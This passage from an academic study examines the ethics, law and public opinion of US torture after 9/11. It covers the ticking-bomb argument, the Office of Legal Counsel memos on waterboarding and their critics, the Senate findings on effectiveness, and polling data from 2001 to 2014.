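7. The law, or government policy, should therefore allow torture in such cases.

Many people will accept torturing the bomber when asked to assume the facts of the ticking-bomb case. The Harvard law professor Alan Dershowitz reported in 2002 that when he asked audiences whether they would support nonlethal torture in such a case, virtually every hand went up. Luban (2005) argues in *Liberalism, Torture, and the Ticking Bomb* that a person who admits she would torture in one imaginary case can no longer say she opposes torture on principle, and can only argue about which cases justify it. The story also makes the torturer look like a conscientious public servant trying to save innocent lives, rather than a sadist.

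Both Scheppele and Luban object that the story assumes knowledge that real interrogators lack. Luban's example is a 1995 case that people often cite in favour of torture. Philippine police tortured a Pakistani bomb-maker and learned of an al-Qaeda plot to blow up eleven American airliners and assassinate the Pope. But they beat and burned him for weeks, nearly killing him, without knowing that the airliner plot existed, so it could not have been their reason for torturing him.

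An example shows how quickly uncertainty accumulates. Suppose a bomb certainly exists. The four probabilities below are illustrative assumptions, since nobody has measured them, and each applies only if the conditions above it hold.

| Condition | Assumed probability |
|---|---|
| The prisoner is the right person | 0.5 |
| He knows where the bomb is now | 0.6 |
| He tells the truth under torture | 0.4 |
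| He tells it in time | 0.3 |

The chance that torture finds the bomb is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.036, or about one in 28. If officials tortured a hundred prisoners at these odds, seventy would have nothing to tell and three or four would reveal the location in time. Raising every figure to 0.8 brings the chance to only 0.41. Torture also has to do better than ordinary questioning. If ordinary questioning gets the truth with a probability of 0.3 instead of 0.4, and just as quickly, it finds the bomb 2.7 percent of the time, so torture adds less than one percentage point.

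The argument for torture can survive low odds. If the bomb would kill a thousand people, raising the chance of stopping it by 0.9 percentage points saves nine lives on average, so someone who counts only lives might still choose torture. Luban recognizes this and asks where the counting would stop. If a one-percent chance of saving a thousand people is worth ten lives, may officials torture nine people for it? May they torture a suspect's child in front of him if that is more likely to make him talk? A defender of this reasoning can fairly reply that the count should include the harm torture does, such as false leads, new recruits for the enemy, and fighters who refuse to surrender. But including those harms makes the calculation much harder, and the ticking bomb example was appealing because it made the choice look simple.

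The argument is weakest at its last step, from a single desperate act to a policy. Scheppele points out that the story leaves "you" alone with the terrorist, whereas a real interrogator is a professional who follows an institution's rules. An institution that tortures needs people trained to do it, and perhaps doctors to keep prisoners alive. It also divides the work, so that a senior official decides whether the emergency is real and an interrogator who never sees the evidence inflicts the pain. Luban argues that such practices escalate. By his account, Israeli interrogators who were allowed to use limited force were torturing two-thirds of their Palestinian captives by the time Israel's Supreme Court intervened in 1999.

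The American programme never closely resembled the ticking-bomb story. Parry, in *States of Torture*, notes that the Justice Department's opinions allowed coercion in circumstances well beyond that scenario. The CIA also left Abu Zubaydah unquestioned for weeks before using the coercive techniques, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that he could stop an imminent attack.

### What should happen to the rule?

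Even people who would torture the imaginary bomber disagree about whether the law should permit it. In November 2001, Dershowitz proposed that judges issue "torture warrants" allowing the FBI to use specified forms of nonlethal physical pressure. He said he opposed torture and wanted less of it, but he argued that officials would torture in a real emergency whatever the law said, and that a warrant would at least limit what they did and make someone answerable for it. Kreimer (2005) replied in *“Torture Lite,” “Full Bodied” Torture, and the Insulation of Legal Conscience* that no procedure can reconcile interrogation by torture with the American constitution.

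The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron objects more broadly that law which allows torture becomes corrupted in its essence, as *Heaven*, an essay in the *UCLA Law Review*, summarizes him. Waldron regards the ban as a symbol of the principle, present throughout the legal system, that law does not govern people by brutality. Lawyers who set the ban aside would therefore find it harder to defend the other rules that rest on this principle. His claim is difficult to test, since countries have tortured while much of their law went on working normally, but it identifies a harm that a calculation about one prisoner leaves out.

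Henry Shue's 1978 article *Torture* is the starting point for much of the philosophical debate. Shue argued that torture violates the principle, binding even in combat, that one must not attack the defenceless. He conceded that torture might be permissible in a case exactly like the imagined ticking bomb, but he wanted it to remain illegal and warned that "artificial cases make bad ethics". Luban (2008), in *Unthinking the Ticking Bomb*, takes the warning to mean that some acts should stay unthinkable, and that the hypothetical turns them into brain-teasers. If an internalized norm works by keeping an option out of people's deliberations, as Kutz argues, then inviting them to weigh torture against lives already weakens the norm, even if they decide against torture. The philosopher Slavoj Žižek similarly predicted in 2002 that accepting torture as a legitimate topic of debate would change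 more than openly advocating it. Parry calls him prescient but notes that opponents of torture regained ground after the Abu Ghraib photographs appeared, so open debate does not always favour the exception.

The law professor Oren Gross would keep the ban absolute and expect officials to break it openly if they thought a catastrophe left them no choice. They would then have to tell the public what they had done and ask it to ratify the act or punish them. The risk of prison should make officials act only when they are very sure. The judge Richard Posner takes a looser position. He would keep the prohibitions in law on the understanding that nobody would enforce them in extreme circumstances. Gross's proposal depends on disclosure, but American officials kept their interrogation methods secret and sought legal protection before using them, so they avoided the risk of punishment that was supposed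 to restrain them.

In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that every government trades liberty against security, and that in an emergency courts and legislatures should largely defer to the executive because it has the best information and can move fastest. They doubt that fear worsens officials' judgment or that emergency powers tend to become permanent. They would allow coercive interrogation within legal limits, much as the law allows police to use deadly force.

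The 2002 approvals are a hard case for Posner and Vermeule, because deference makes sense if the executive knows more, and those approvals rested on unchecked and mistaken claims about Abu Zubaydah. Posner and Vermeule could answer that a judge in July 2002 would have had the same bad information. That is probably true if the judge heard only from the CIA, but less likely if the judge also heard from the FBI agents who had been getting Abu Zubaydah to talk.

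### Did the methods work?

A plea of necessity depends on the factual claim that the methods produced vital information which nothing else would have produced in time. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence rejected this claim in 2014. *The danger of “new norms” and the continuing relevance of IHL* (2016) summarizes the committee's findings that the CIA's own review showed the programme had not been effective, and that the agency went on claiming it had. Seven of the 39 prisoners known to have undergone the techniques gave no intelligence while in CIA custody. Others had given theirs before the techniques began, and several made things up. The committee also examined twenty successes that the agency had frequently credited to the techniques. It found that some were unrelated to anything the prisoners said during or after the techniques, and that in the rest the CIA had wrongly said the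 information was otherwise unavailable.

In its June 2013 response, the CIA maintained that prisoners who underwent the techniques gave intelligence that helped disrupt plots and capture terrorists. But it took no position on whether it could have obtained that intelligence in other ways, and said that nobody would ever know. It also accepted that it had not evaluated the techniques systematically.

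The agency defended the claim that useful information came from these prisoners, while the committee asked whether the techniques had produced anything that ordinary questioning could not, so the dispute is narrower than it sounds. The techniques were necessary only if ordinary questioning could not have produced the same information, and in 2013 the CIA declined to claim that. This doesn't prove that the techniques never worked, because no comparable group of prisoners was questioned without them. The political scientist Robert Jervis criticized both documents in 2015. The CIA portrayed its methods as too mild to be torture but harsh enough to break hardened terrorists, which he called "too convenient to be true".

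False information also does harm. Pakistan handed Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi to the United States around the start of 2002. By some accounts, he was talking to FBI agents when the CIA sent him to Egypt, where interrogators tortured him. He told them that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members to use chemical and biological weapons. Colin Powell repeated the claim to the United Nations in February 2003, as part of the case for invading Iraq, and al-Libi later withdrew it.

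Much of the later scholarship is sceptical that torture works. D'Ambruoso concludes that it is usually a poor way to gather intelligence, chiefly because people in pain will say anything to make it stop. The neuroscientist Shane O'Mara argued in 2015 that extreme stress and lack of sleep damage the memory that interrogators rely on. The political scientist Ron Hassner makes the most careful argument that torture can work in *Anatomy of Torture* (2022), a study of the Spanish Inquisition's archives. He finds that inquisitors obtained reliable information by torture. They worked slowly and methodically, used torture mainly to test evidence they already had, and treated the results with caution.

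Hassner's evidence makes it hard to claim that torture never works. But it doesn't support the ticking-bomb argument, because the inquisitors succeeded by taking their time, which is impossible in an emergency. Hassner says that torture will not find the ticking bomb, and that opponents would do better to argue that torture is wrong than that it is useless.

### Would the threat alone have produced the policy?

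An exceptional threat does not seem to be enough on its own to break the norm. Bombers killed more than 190 people on trains in Madrid in March 2004 and 52 people in London in July 2005, and neither Spain nor Britain set up a programme like the CIA's. d'Ambruoso attributes Europe's better record partly to regulations that cover the grey area around torture as well as torture itself. The comparison is imperfect because the attacks were much smaller than those of 11 September, and because by July 2005 the British government had seen from the Abu Ghraib photographs the damage such policies could do. Officials in other democracies have also sanctioned torture when they felt under siege, as in France's war in Algeria and in Israel before 1999.

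Fear alone cannot explain why some American officials turned to torture after 9/11 and others didn't. The FBI faced the same enemy as the CIA and wanted the same information, but its interrogators did not share the belief that harsher methods worked better. Fear was widespread throughout the autumn of 2001, yet the CIA's lawyers began drafting defences for torture only in late November, and d'Ambruoso cannot say what changed that month.

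Earlier practice, which d'Ambruoso traces back to the Philippines, is one possible explanation. Schiemann (2020), reviewing *Civilizing Torture* by the historian W. Fitzhugh Brundage, reports Brundage's view that American debates about torture have followed a predictable pattern since the colonial period. On this account, declaring an enemy too unusual for the rules to apply was nothing new. But the CIA was not ready to torture in 2001. It had run no interrogation programme of its own since the Cold War, and three of its officers refused training in the techniques. Its history supplied precedents but did not make the decision inevitable.

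The vagueness of the word "torture" helps to explain how officials reconciled the policy with the ban. d'Ambruoso remarks that nobody commits "a little bit of cannibalism", whereas officials could tell themselves that a few more hours without sleep fell short of torture. But vagueness cannot explain the policy's timing, because the definition had been just as vague before the attacks.

d'Ambruoso puts more weight on a belief that whoever is willing to break the rules has the advantage. He offers a striking parallel from the 1930s, when Japanese officers took an interest in germ warfare partly because a treaty had banned it, which suggested to them that it must make a great weapon. American officials showed similar instincts. Offered three strategies for questioning Abu Zubaydah in April 2002, CIA headquarters chose the most coercive. Bush recalled in 2009 that after the capture of Khalid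 Sheikh Mohammed, the first thing to ask was what the law allowed. He did not mention asking which interrogators had the best record. The belief also fits the choice of the CIA over the more experienced FBI. Some of the evidence could equally point to revenge, though. Black promised the White House that al-Qaeda's members would have "flies walking across their eyeballs", and it is hard to see the repeated waterboarding of Mohammed as a calm search for facts.

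Cheney's views on presidential power also predated his vice presidency. As an aide to President Gerald Ford in the 1970s, he resented Congress's investigations of the CIA, and as a member of Congress he defended presidential power during the Iran-Contra affair, a scandal over secret arms sales. The attacks gave him a chance to act on those views. His views explain why the White House limited Congress's involvement better than they explain what interrogators did, because a president can claim vast powers without using them to torture anyone.

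These explanations are compatible, and none of them explains the timing without the attacks. The sense of exceptional danger made officials willing to reconsider a rule they had recently endorsed without reservation. Their next steps depended on their existing beliefs about harshness and presidential power, and on whether anyone outside their circle could object.

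## How did government lawyers permit the methods without repealing the ban?

Officials who wanted to use the CIA's methods risked prosecution under the federal torture statute, which carries a maximum penalty of twenty years in prison, or death if the prisoner dies. The Bush administration never asked Congress to repeal or amend this law. Instead, lawyers in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) interpreted it so narrowly that the methods fell outside it, and then argued that even torture might go unpunished.

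OLC issued three documents on 1 August 2002. The longest, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (Bybee, 2002), gave the White House a general reading of the statute. Jay Bybee, who headed OLC, signed the opinion, but John Yoo drafted most of it. A classified opinion applied the same reading to the ten techniques planned for Abu Zubaydah, and a letter from Yoo dealt with international law.

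### Narrowing the definition

The statute defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering" on someone in the torturer's custody. Mental pain qualifies only if it amounts to "prolonged mental harm" caused by one of four things: severe physical pain, inflicted or threatened; mind-altering drugs or similar procedures; a threat of imminent death; or a threat to do any of these things to someone else. This restriction came from a condition that the United States attached to the Convention against Torture when ratifying it, not from OLC.

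The statute doesn't define severe physical pain. Bybee started with dictionaries, which define it as pain that is hard to endure. He then turned to laws on health benefits, which define a medical emergency as symptoms, including severe pain, that could signal a danger to life or to an organ. From these he concluded that physical pain amounts to torture only if it matches the pain of serious injury, "such as organ failure, impairment of bodily function, or even death". The conclusion does not follow, because the health laws don't set a threshold for severe pain. They treat it as a possible sign of danger, as when a patient with severe stomach pain needs a doctor because the cause might be a burst appendix.

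Bybee read the requirement of intent just as narrowly. Severe pain had to be the interrogator's "precise objective", and knowing that it would result was not enough. He illustrated this with a Supreme Court example of a man who robs a bank and waits to be caught because he wants treatment for alcoholism in prison. The man knowingly takes the money but does not intend to keep it. Interrogators usually want information, so on this reading many could say that pain was not their objective. A prosecutor could reply that someone who hurts a prisoner to make him talk does intend the pain, as a means to an end.

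Bybee conceded that a jury would probably infer intent if an interrogator knew what his actions would cause. But he added that an interrogator had a complete defence if he honestly believed his actions would not cause the prohibited harm, even if that belief was unreasonable. Bybee was in effect telling officials how to prepare this defence before they interrogated anyone. They could show an honest belief by consulting experts, surveying professional literature or reviewing past experience, and he cited a case suggesting that relying on a lawyer's advice could also help.

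Bybee's best precedent was a 1978 ruling by the European Court of Human Rights on five methods that Britain had used together on prisoners in Northern Ireland: wall-standing, hooding, loud noise, sleep deprivation and reduced food and drink. The court called them inhuman and degrading but not torture. This supported Bybee's claim that only extreme treatment counts as torture. It gave less support to the policy, because the methods were still illegal under the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits inhuman treatment as well as torture.

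### Excusing torture itself

In the last two parts of his opinion, Bybee argues that the law might not punish even an interrogator who had violated the torture ban.

Bybee's boldest argument was that, because the president is commander in chief, Congress could no more regulate the interrogation of enemy fighters than it could direct troop movements on a battlefield. He concluded that the torture statute did not apply to interrogations that the president ordered in wartime, and that if Congress had meant it to, the Justice Department could not enforce it. The opinion does not mention *Youngstown*, the 1952 case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. It also does not discuss Congress's constitutional power to make rules for the armed forces and about captures in war.

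Bybee also argued that an interrogator could plead necessity, the defence that breaking the law prevented a greater harm. He wrote that the harm done in an interrogation would "pale to insignificance" beside an attack that could kill thousands. The plea would be stronger if officials were more certain that the prisoner had information needed to prevent the attack, and if the attack was likelier and deadlier. But he acknowledged that the plea would fail if the interrogator knew of a less harmful alternative. That would have made it difficult to use for the interrogation of Abu Zubaydah, who had already given the FBI information under ordinary questioning.

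Self-defence was harder to argue, because a prisoner is not attacking anyone. Bybee reasoned that a prisoner who had helped plan an attack shared responsibility for it, like someone who supplies ammunition to a gunman. He also argued that the attack did not have to be imminent, as long as it was becoming more certain.

The necessity argument is inconsistent with an earlier part of the same opinion. Israel's Supreme Court had ruled in 1999 that interrogators might be able to plead necessity for certain harsh methods. Bybee inferred that the judges could not have considered the methods torture, because the Convention allows no exceptions. A few pages later, he offered American interrogators a necessity defence to a charge of torture. He explained in a footnote that Congress had not copied the Convention's ban on exceptions into the American statute. Yet Yoo's letter to the White House on the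 same day (Office of Legal Counsel, 2002) said that the country's duty under the Convention was "identical" to the standard in the statute. The lawyers relied on a difference between the two texts to justify an exception, while treating them as the same to show that the United States would keep its treaty obligations.

Lawyers in court often argue in the alternative, saying that their client did not do it and that, if he did, he had a good excuse. A judge then hears the other side. OLC also argued in the alternative, but it was advising a client and had no opponent, so officials heard only that they had a defence at every stage.

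In an opinion for the Defense Department on 14 March 2003, Yoo repeated much of the reasoning and extended it. He argued that the Fifth and Eighth Amendments did not protect foreign enemy fighters held abroad. He also argued that ordinary criminal laws, including those against assault and maiming, did not apply to properly authorized military interrogations of these prisoners.

### Waterboarding under the statute

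The classified opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (2002), shows how the reasoning produced permission for waterboarding. The CIA told OLC that interrogators would pour the water for 20 to 40 seconds, let the prisoner take three or four breaths, and then perhaps repeat the procedure. One application would probably last no more than twenty minutes. OLC went through the elements of the crime in turn:

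| Question | OLC's answer for waterboarding |
|---|---|
| Does it cause severe physical pain? | No. The prisoner feels that he is drowning, but it does him no physical harm. |
| Does it cause severe physical suffering? | No. "Pain or suffering" is a single concept, and in any case the episode is too short. |
| Is it one of the four listed causes of mental harm? | Yes. It is a threat of imminent death, because anyone in the prisoner's position would feel that he was drowning. |
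| Does prolonged mental harm result? | No. Such harm lasts for months or years, and relief comes almost as soon as the interrogator lifts the cloth. |
| Does the interrogator specifically intend severe pain or prolonged harm? | No. The CIA has consulted experts and honestly expects neither. |

To convict, a prosecutor would need to prove intent and either severe physical pain or suffering, or prolonged mental harm from a listed cause. OLC admitted that waterboarding threatened the prisoner with death, so its conclusion depended heavily on the prediction that he would recover quickly. Bybee gave mock executions as an example of a threat of imminent death, but the same reasoning would let an interrogator stage one if he honestly believed it would do no lasting harm.

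The prediction of no lasting harm rested on the military's SERE training. Of 26,829 students who took the Air Force version between 1992 and 2001, only 0.14 percent left for psychological reasons. But the official who supplied these figures had no experience with the waterboard. The evidence on waterboarding came from the Navy's course, and the CIA said its psychologists knew of no significant long-term harm there. When OLC found that waterboarding was a threat of death, it considered the prisoner's point of view, noting that he would not know about the medical precautions. But it ruled out lasting harm using evidence from volunteers, who could stop the exercise.

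OLC limited its advice to the facts the CIA provided. It also warned that no court had interpreted the statute and that nobody had been prosecuted under it.

### The replacement opinions

OLC, then under Jack Goldsmith, withdrew Bybee's general opinion in June 2004, the month it reached the newspapers. Daniel Levin, the office's acting head, signed a replacement on 30 December, and OLC put it on its website the same day. The replacement, *Definition of Torture Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340–2340A* (Department of Justice, 2004), begins by calling torture abhorrent to American law and values. Levin rejected the comparison with organ failure, pointing out that the health-benefit laws treat severe pain as a possible sign of a dangerous condition and do not define it. He also accepted that physical suffering could amount to torture without severe pain if it was intense and lasted for some time.

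Levin left out the sections on presidential power and criminal defences. He called them unnecessary because the president had directed Americans not to torture, but did not say they were wrong. He wrote in a footnote that he had reviewed OLC's earlier opinions on the treatment of prisoners and did not believe that "any of their conclusions would be different" under the new standards.

The Justice Department continued to approve the CIA's techniques after the change. Levin's successor, Steven Bradbury, signed two classified opinions on 10 May 2005, which the department's ethics office, the Office of Professional Responsibility, later summarized. He concluded in one that the individual techniques did not violate the torture statute, and in the other that combining them did not either. He approved waterboarding with limits, including a maximum of two sessions a day and five days of use in a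 month. In a third opinion, on 30 May, he concluded that the methods did not breach the Convention's separate rule against cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment.

Schmidt and Sikkink describe the replacement opinions as more consistent with international law. That is a fair description of Levin's definition of torture, but not of what OLC permitted. OLC had never based its approval of waterboarding on the organ-failure standard alone. It had also reasoned that waterboarding caused no prolonged mental harm, which the statute requires for mental suffering to count as torture, and that each episode was short, which Levin's new test for physical suffering made relevant again.

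### Protection from prosecution

The opinions gave the CIA something close to the promise of non-prosecution its lawyers had considered requesting. Goldsmith later wrote that OLC had the power to hand out "get-out-of-jail-free cards". The Justice Department decides whether to bring federal charges, and any prosecution would have required it to charge people for doing what its own lawyers had told them was legal. A defendant could also use the advice as evidence of good faith and argue to a judge that it was unfair for the government to punish conduct it had approved.

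Interrogators remained protected after the opinions were withdrawn. In 2005 Congress gave officials a defence if they had not known that an authorized interrogation practice was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense would not have known it either. The law made reliance on a lawyer's advice an important factor, and in 2006 Congress extended the defence to cover conduct since 11 September 2001. Schmidt and Sikkink call this retroactive immunity, which is a little too strong because a defendant could still lose. But in 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder announced that the Justice Department would not prosecute anyone who had acted in good faith and within OLC's guidance, so interrogators who met those conditions never had to raise the defence.

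An American opinion could not bind foreign or international courts, so Yoo addressed that risk separately in his letter. He advised that no international court could review American conduct under the Convention, and that the Convention's monitoring committee could only conduct studies. He thought the International Criminal Court had no jurisdiction over interrogations of al-Qaeda members, though he could not rule out a "rogue prosecutor". The letter was careless in places. For example, Yoo wrote that only Germany appeared to have commented on the American reservations to the Convention, overlooking Finland's 1996 objection.

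### Disputing the label or the rule?

Scholars disagree about what kind of challenge these opinions posed to the torture ban. Birdsall (2016), in *But we don't call it 'torture'!*, argues that the administration disputed the norm's "meaning-in-use" but not its validity. "Meaning-in-use" is the political scientist Antje Wiener's term for how people interpret a norm in a particular situation. Bush's lawyers took the Convention seriously enough to cite it repeatedly and to twist their description of the policy until it seemed to comply. Birdsall thinks the opinions provoked resistance that clarified the prohibition and arguably strengthened it in the longer term.

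Schmidt and Sikkink, who call the American conduct "covert validity contestation", answer that the lawyers in effect justified exceptions to a rule that allows none. The documents support each side in different places. The classified opinion, which the CIA acted on, rests on the definition of torture and the interrogators' intent, much as one would expect from Birdsall's account. It does not rely on presidential power, necessity or self-defence. This also gives some support to the statement by Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel, to reporters in June 2004 that the broad discussion of presidential power was unnecessary to support any action Bush had taken.

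But Birdsall's reading cannot account for the final parts of Bybee's opinion or Yoo's claims about war powers in March 2003, where both lawyers argued that officials may sometimes torture. It also doesn't fit Birdsall's own account of the administration's public arguments. Officials first denied that systematic torture had happened, then called it something else, and finally said that exceptional circumstances justified what they had done. That last claim conflicts with the core of the ban, whatever officials call the methods. Covert validity contestation therefore better describes the general opinions, while the classified opinion mostly disputed whether the methods counted as torture.

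In *Plausible Legality* (2018), the political scientist Rebecca Sanders offers a reason why the administration wanted both kinds of argument. During the Cold War, she argues, officials relied on secrecy and plausible deniability, but after 2001 they sought a legal justification credible enough to protect them. On this view, the arguments only had to look enough like law for officials to rely on them, even if they were not the best reading of it. Levin's footnote and the protection that continued after OLC withdrew Bybee's opinion both fit her account well. The contrast with the Cold War is less clear, because the legal justification also depended on secrecy. Bybee's opinion guided policy for almost two years while it was secret, and OLC abandoned it within weeks of its publication.

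Jeremy Waldron objected in 2005 to working out how much pain an interrogator may inflict. He argued that a driver has a legitimate interest in knowing the exact speed limit, but a husband should not be asking how far he can push his wife around before it counts as domestic violence. A defender of the opinions could reply that some pressure in questioning is lawful, so interrogators need to know where the limit is. Waldron also feared more broadly that setting aside the ban on torture would damage the rest of the law. The March 2003 opinion gives that fear some support, because Yoo had to weaken the laws on assault and maiming as well to protect military interrogators. But he did so only for wartime interrogations, and OLC later withdrew that opinion too, so the damage did not spread through criminal law generally.

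### The drafters' defence and the ethics review

Since leaving the government, Yoo has defended his work by arguing that Congress chose to criminalize only severe pain, and that officers facing the threat of another attack deserved a clear answer about what the law allowed. Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made a similar argument in the *Wall Street Journal* in July 2004, calling the general opinion a dispassionate legal analysis that properly left morality and policy to others. Yoo also cites Levin's footnote as evidence that the 2004 opinion changed little except appearances, and many of his critics would agree with him on that point.

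The law professor Dale Carpenter is more sympathetic to Bybee than most critics. He accepts that a lawyer in 2002 might reasonably have resolved a doubtful case in favour of security. But he argues that waterboarding was not a doubtful case, because making someone fear imminent drowning is a death threat. He also notes that OLC approved keeping a prisoner awake for up to eleven days without considering how interrogators would do it.

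Other lawyers were harsher. Harold Koh, by then dean of Yale Law School, called the general opinion "blatantly wrong", and the law professor Cass Sunstein called it "embarrassingly weak". More than a hundred lawyers, law professors and retired judges asked for an investigation into how OLC came to write it.

The DOJ Office of Professional Responsibility opened a formal investigation in October 2004. Officials told the investigators that most of Yoo's emails had been deleted and could not be recovered, and John Ashcroft, the former attorney general, declined to be interviewed. In its final report, dated July 2009, the office found that Yoo and Bybee had committed professional misconduct by failing to give "thorough, objective or candid legal advice". It noted that the flaws in the general opinion consistently favoured a permissive view of the statute. This finding does the most damage to the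 claim that the analysis was dispassionate, because honest mistakes would probably have gone in both directions.

David Margolis, a senior career lawyer in the Justice Department, overruled the finding of misconduct on 5 January 2010. He held that the investigators had not shown that Yoo and Bybee had violated a known and unambiguous professional standard. But he found that both men had used poor judgment by overstating the certainty of their conclusions and giving too little attention to opposing arguments. Because of his decision, the department did not refer them to state bar authorities for discipline. Bybee remained a federal appeals judge, a post he had held since 2003, and Yoo continued to teach law at Berkeley.

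## Did the American public turn against the prohibition?

While officials were approving the CIA's methods in secret, more Americans opposed torture than supported it. Support grew later, mostly after the public learned what the government was doing, and first reached a narrow majority in 2009. It is harder to say how far opinion moved, because small changes in a question could shift the answers by twenty points or more.

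### The polls from 2001 to 2009

*U.S. Public Opinion on Torture, 2001–2009*, published by Gronke, Rejali and colleagues in 2010, is the fullest collection of early polls, with 32 national polls covering about 30,000 people. On average, 55 percent opposed torture and 41 percent favoured it. In October 2001, weeks after the attacks, Gallup asked whether people would let the government torture known terrorists who knew details of future attacks, and 53 percent said no. None of the polls from the Bush years found a majority in favour of torture, although many journalists assumed that most Americans supported it.

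Gronke and colleagues overstate their case in places. They write that torture never had majority support during the nine years, but their own table shows 52 percent in favour in June 2009 and 54 percent that November. They also describe most Americans as opposed throughout Bush's presidency, but in four polls from those years fewer than half of respondents opposed torture, and in March 2003 opposition exceeded support by only 44 percent to 42.

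A bigger difficulty is that Gronke and colleagues counted people as opponents of torture if they told Pew it could "rarely" be justified. The ban has no exceptions, so those people disagree with its core. In April 2009, Pew asked 742 adults whether torturing suspected terrorists to gain important information could be justified, and 15 percent said often, 34 percent sometimes, 22 percent rarely and 25 percent never (Pew Research Center, *Public Remains Divided Over Use of Torture*, 2009). If only "never" counts as support for the ban, just a quarter of Americans supported the rule their government had ratified.

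But many more people rejected torture absolutely when a poll offered only two answers. In a May 2004 ABC News/*Washington Post* poll, 63 percent said torture was never acceptable, rather than acceptable in some cases. Many people who would answer "rarely" seem to choose "never" when "rarely" isn't an option.

Pew's series is the best guide to change over time because it kept the question wording the same. The figures below come from Gronke and colleagues and from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of torture in fighting terrorism have been mixed* (2014), which also includes a similar poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC.

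| Date | Often or sometimes justified (%) | Rarely or never justified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| July 2004 | 43 | 53 |
| October 2006 | 46 | 51 |
| November 2007 | 48 | 48 |
| February 2009 | 44 | 51 |
| April 2009 | 49 | 47 |
| November 2009 | 54 | 41 |
| August 2011 | 53 | 42 |
| August 2013 (AP-NORC) | 50 | 47 |

A poll of 742 people has a sampling error of nearly four points, so the smaller movements may be noise. The ten-point rise in support for torture between 2004 and 2011 is probably real. Americans went from leaning against torture to leaning towards it, but opposition did not collapse.

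### What the question does to the answer

In March 2003 Fox News asked about using "any means necessary, including physical torture" to obtain information that would protect the country from attack, and 42 percent were in favour. Six months later ABC News asked about physically torturing suspects "in an attempt to get information", and only 23 percent were in favour. The Fox wording implied that torture would produce the information and that the information would protect people. The invasion of Iraq, which began in the month of the Fox poll, may account for some of the difference.

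Similarly, 15 percent told *Time* magazine's pollster in August 2006 that the government should allow torture of suspected terrorists, yet two months later 46 percent told Pew that it was often or sometimes justified. Only Pew's question mentioned gaining important information. Certainty about the prisoner's guilt seems to have mattered less. Gallup asked in January 2005 about "known terrorists" who knew of future attacks, and in November about suspects who *might* know of them. Support was 39 percent in January and 38 percent in November.

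Nearly all these questions were about terrorism, so they do not show what Americans thought about torturing prisoners in general. World Public Opinion, a polling project, came closer to measuring that in July 2006. It first told people that most countries had agreed to rules against torturing prisoners, then asked whether terrorism justified an exception. Thirty-six percent said it did, and 58 percent wanted to keep the rules.

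Naming the methods changed the answers again. In 2004 the Program on International Policy Attitudes (PIPA) described a prisoner who very probably knew about a possible attack and asked which methods people would favour. ABC News and the *Washington Post* asked more simply whether each method was acceptable in some cases. Gronke and colleagues set the results side by side:

| Method | PIPA: in favour (%) | ABC/*Post*: acceptable in some cases (%) |
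|---|---|---|
| Preventing sleep | 65 | 66 |
| Loud noise for long periods | 56 | 54 |
| Stress positions | 52 | not asked |
| Withholding food and water | 44 | 38 |
| Extreme heat or cold | 34 | 40 |
| Punching or kicking | 18 | 29 |
| Electric shocks | 19 | 17 |
| Holding the head under water | 17 | 21 |
| Sexual humiliation | 10 | 16 |

The two questions produced very similar results, even though only one described something close to a ticking bomb. People seem to have reacted mainly to the act itself. They were also more willing to accept methods that leave no marks, although their dislike of sexual humiliation shows that they cared about more than physical injury.

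Support for a single method also depended on how the question described it. In January 2005, 49 percent told Gallup it was right to deprive prisoners of sleep "for several days", according to its *A Retrospective Look at How Americans View Torture*. Gronke and colleagues treat the question about holding a prisoner's head under water as a question about waterboarding, though the two practices are only roughly similar. CNN described waterboarding more accurately in 2007 and found 40 percent willing to allow it. Some of the apparent growth in support for waterboarding may therefore come from better descriptions.

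More people supported the methods when they were described vaguely than supported most of them by name. In 2009, 55 percent of respondents told Gallup that "harsh interrogation techniques" had been justified. The vague terms the administration preferred therefore helped it politically as well as legally, because people could approve of harsh interrogation while imagining something milder than what the CIA did.

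Nylen and Carpenter (2019), in *Questions of life and death*, argue that polling may weaken the norm it is supposed to measure. They collected American survey questions about enhanced interrogation and targeted killing (the government's deliberate killing of chosen suspects) and recorded whether each question explained the law. They labelled a question "Priming for Violation" if it left the law out and invited people to consider whether, or when, an absolutely prohibited practice might be appropriate or effective. Like Luban in his criticism of the ticking-bomb scenario, they argue that people who answer such questions learn that torture is a policy option on which reasonable people differ.

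The argument is plausible for the moment of answering, when people often form an opinion on the spot, but it is less clear that one telephone call changes anyone's views for long. In *Breaking Bad?*, Carpenter, Montgomery and Nylen later tested in an experiment whether surveys about breaking the laws of war affect people's sensitivity to those laws. Polls may have a more lasting influence through the news. Nylen and Carpenter cite research by Miller, Gronke and Rejali showing that people's answers depend heavily on what they think others believe, an impression they may have picked up from headlines about earlier polls.

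### After the Senate report

The Senate intelligence committee published its findings on the CIA programme in December 2014, and four pollsters quickly asked whether the agency's conduct had been justified. HuffPost's *Polls Differ On Whether Torture Can Be Justified* (2014) compared their wording:

| Pollster | What it asked about | Justified (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ABC/*Washington Post* | CIA "treatment of suspected terrorists" | 59 |
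| Pew | CIA "interrogation methods" after 11 September | 51 |
| CBS | "Water boarding and other aggressive interrogation methods" | 49 |
| HuffPost/YouGov | "The use of torture against suspected terrorists" | 48 |

The ABC/*Post* figure is the outlier, and HuffPost suggests that earlier parts of the poll may explain it. The poll's interviewers had already told people that the CIA disputed the report, and had asked whether the treatment produced important information that could not have been obtained any other way.

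Euphemism explains only part of this support. The Washington Times (2014) reported that seven in ten people told CBS that waterboarding was torture, and 49 percent said such methods were sometimes justified. Even if everyone who did not consider waterboarding torture approved of the methods, at least about 19 percent of the sample must have considered it torture and approved anyway. Their support did not depend on the Bush officials' claim that the United States did not torture.

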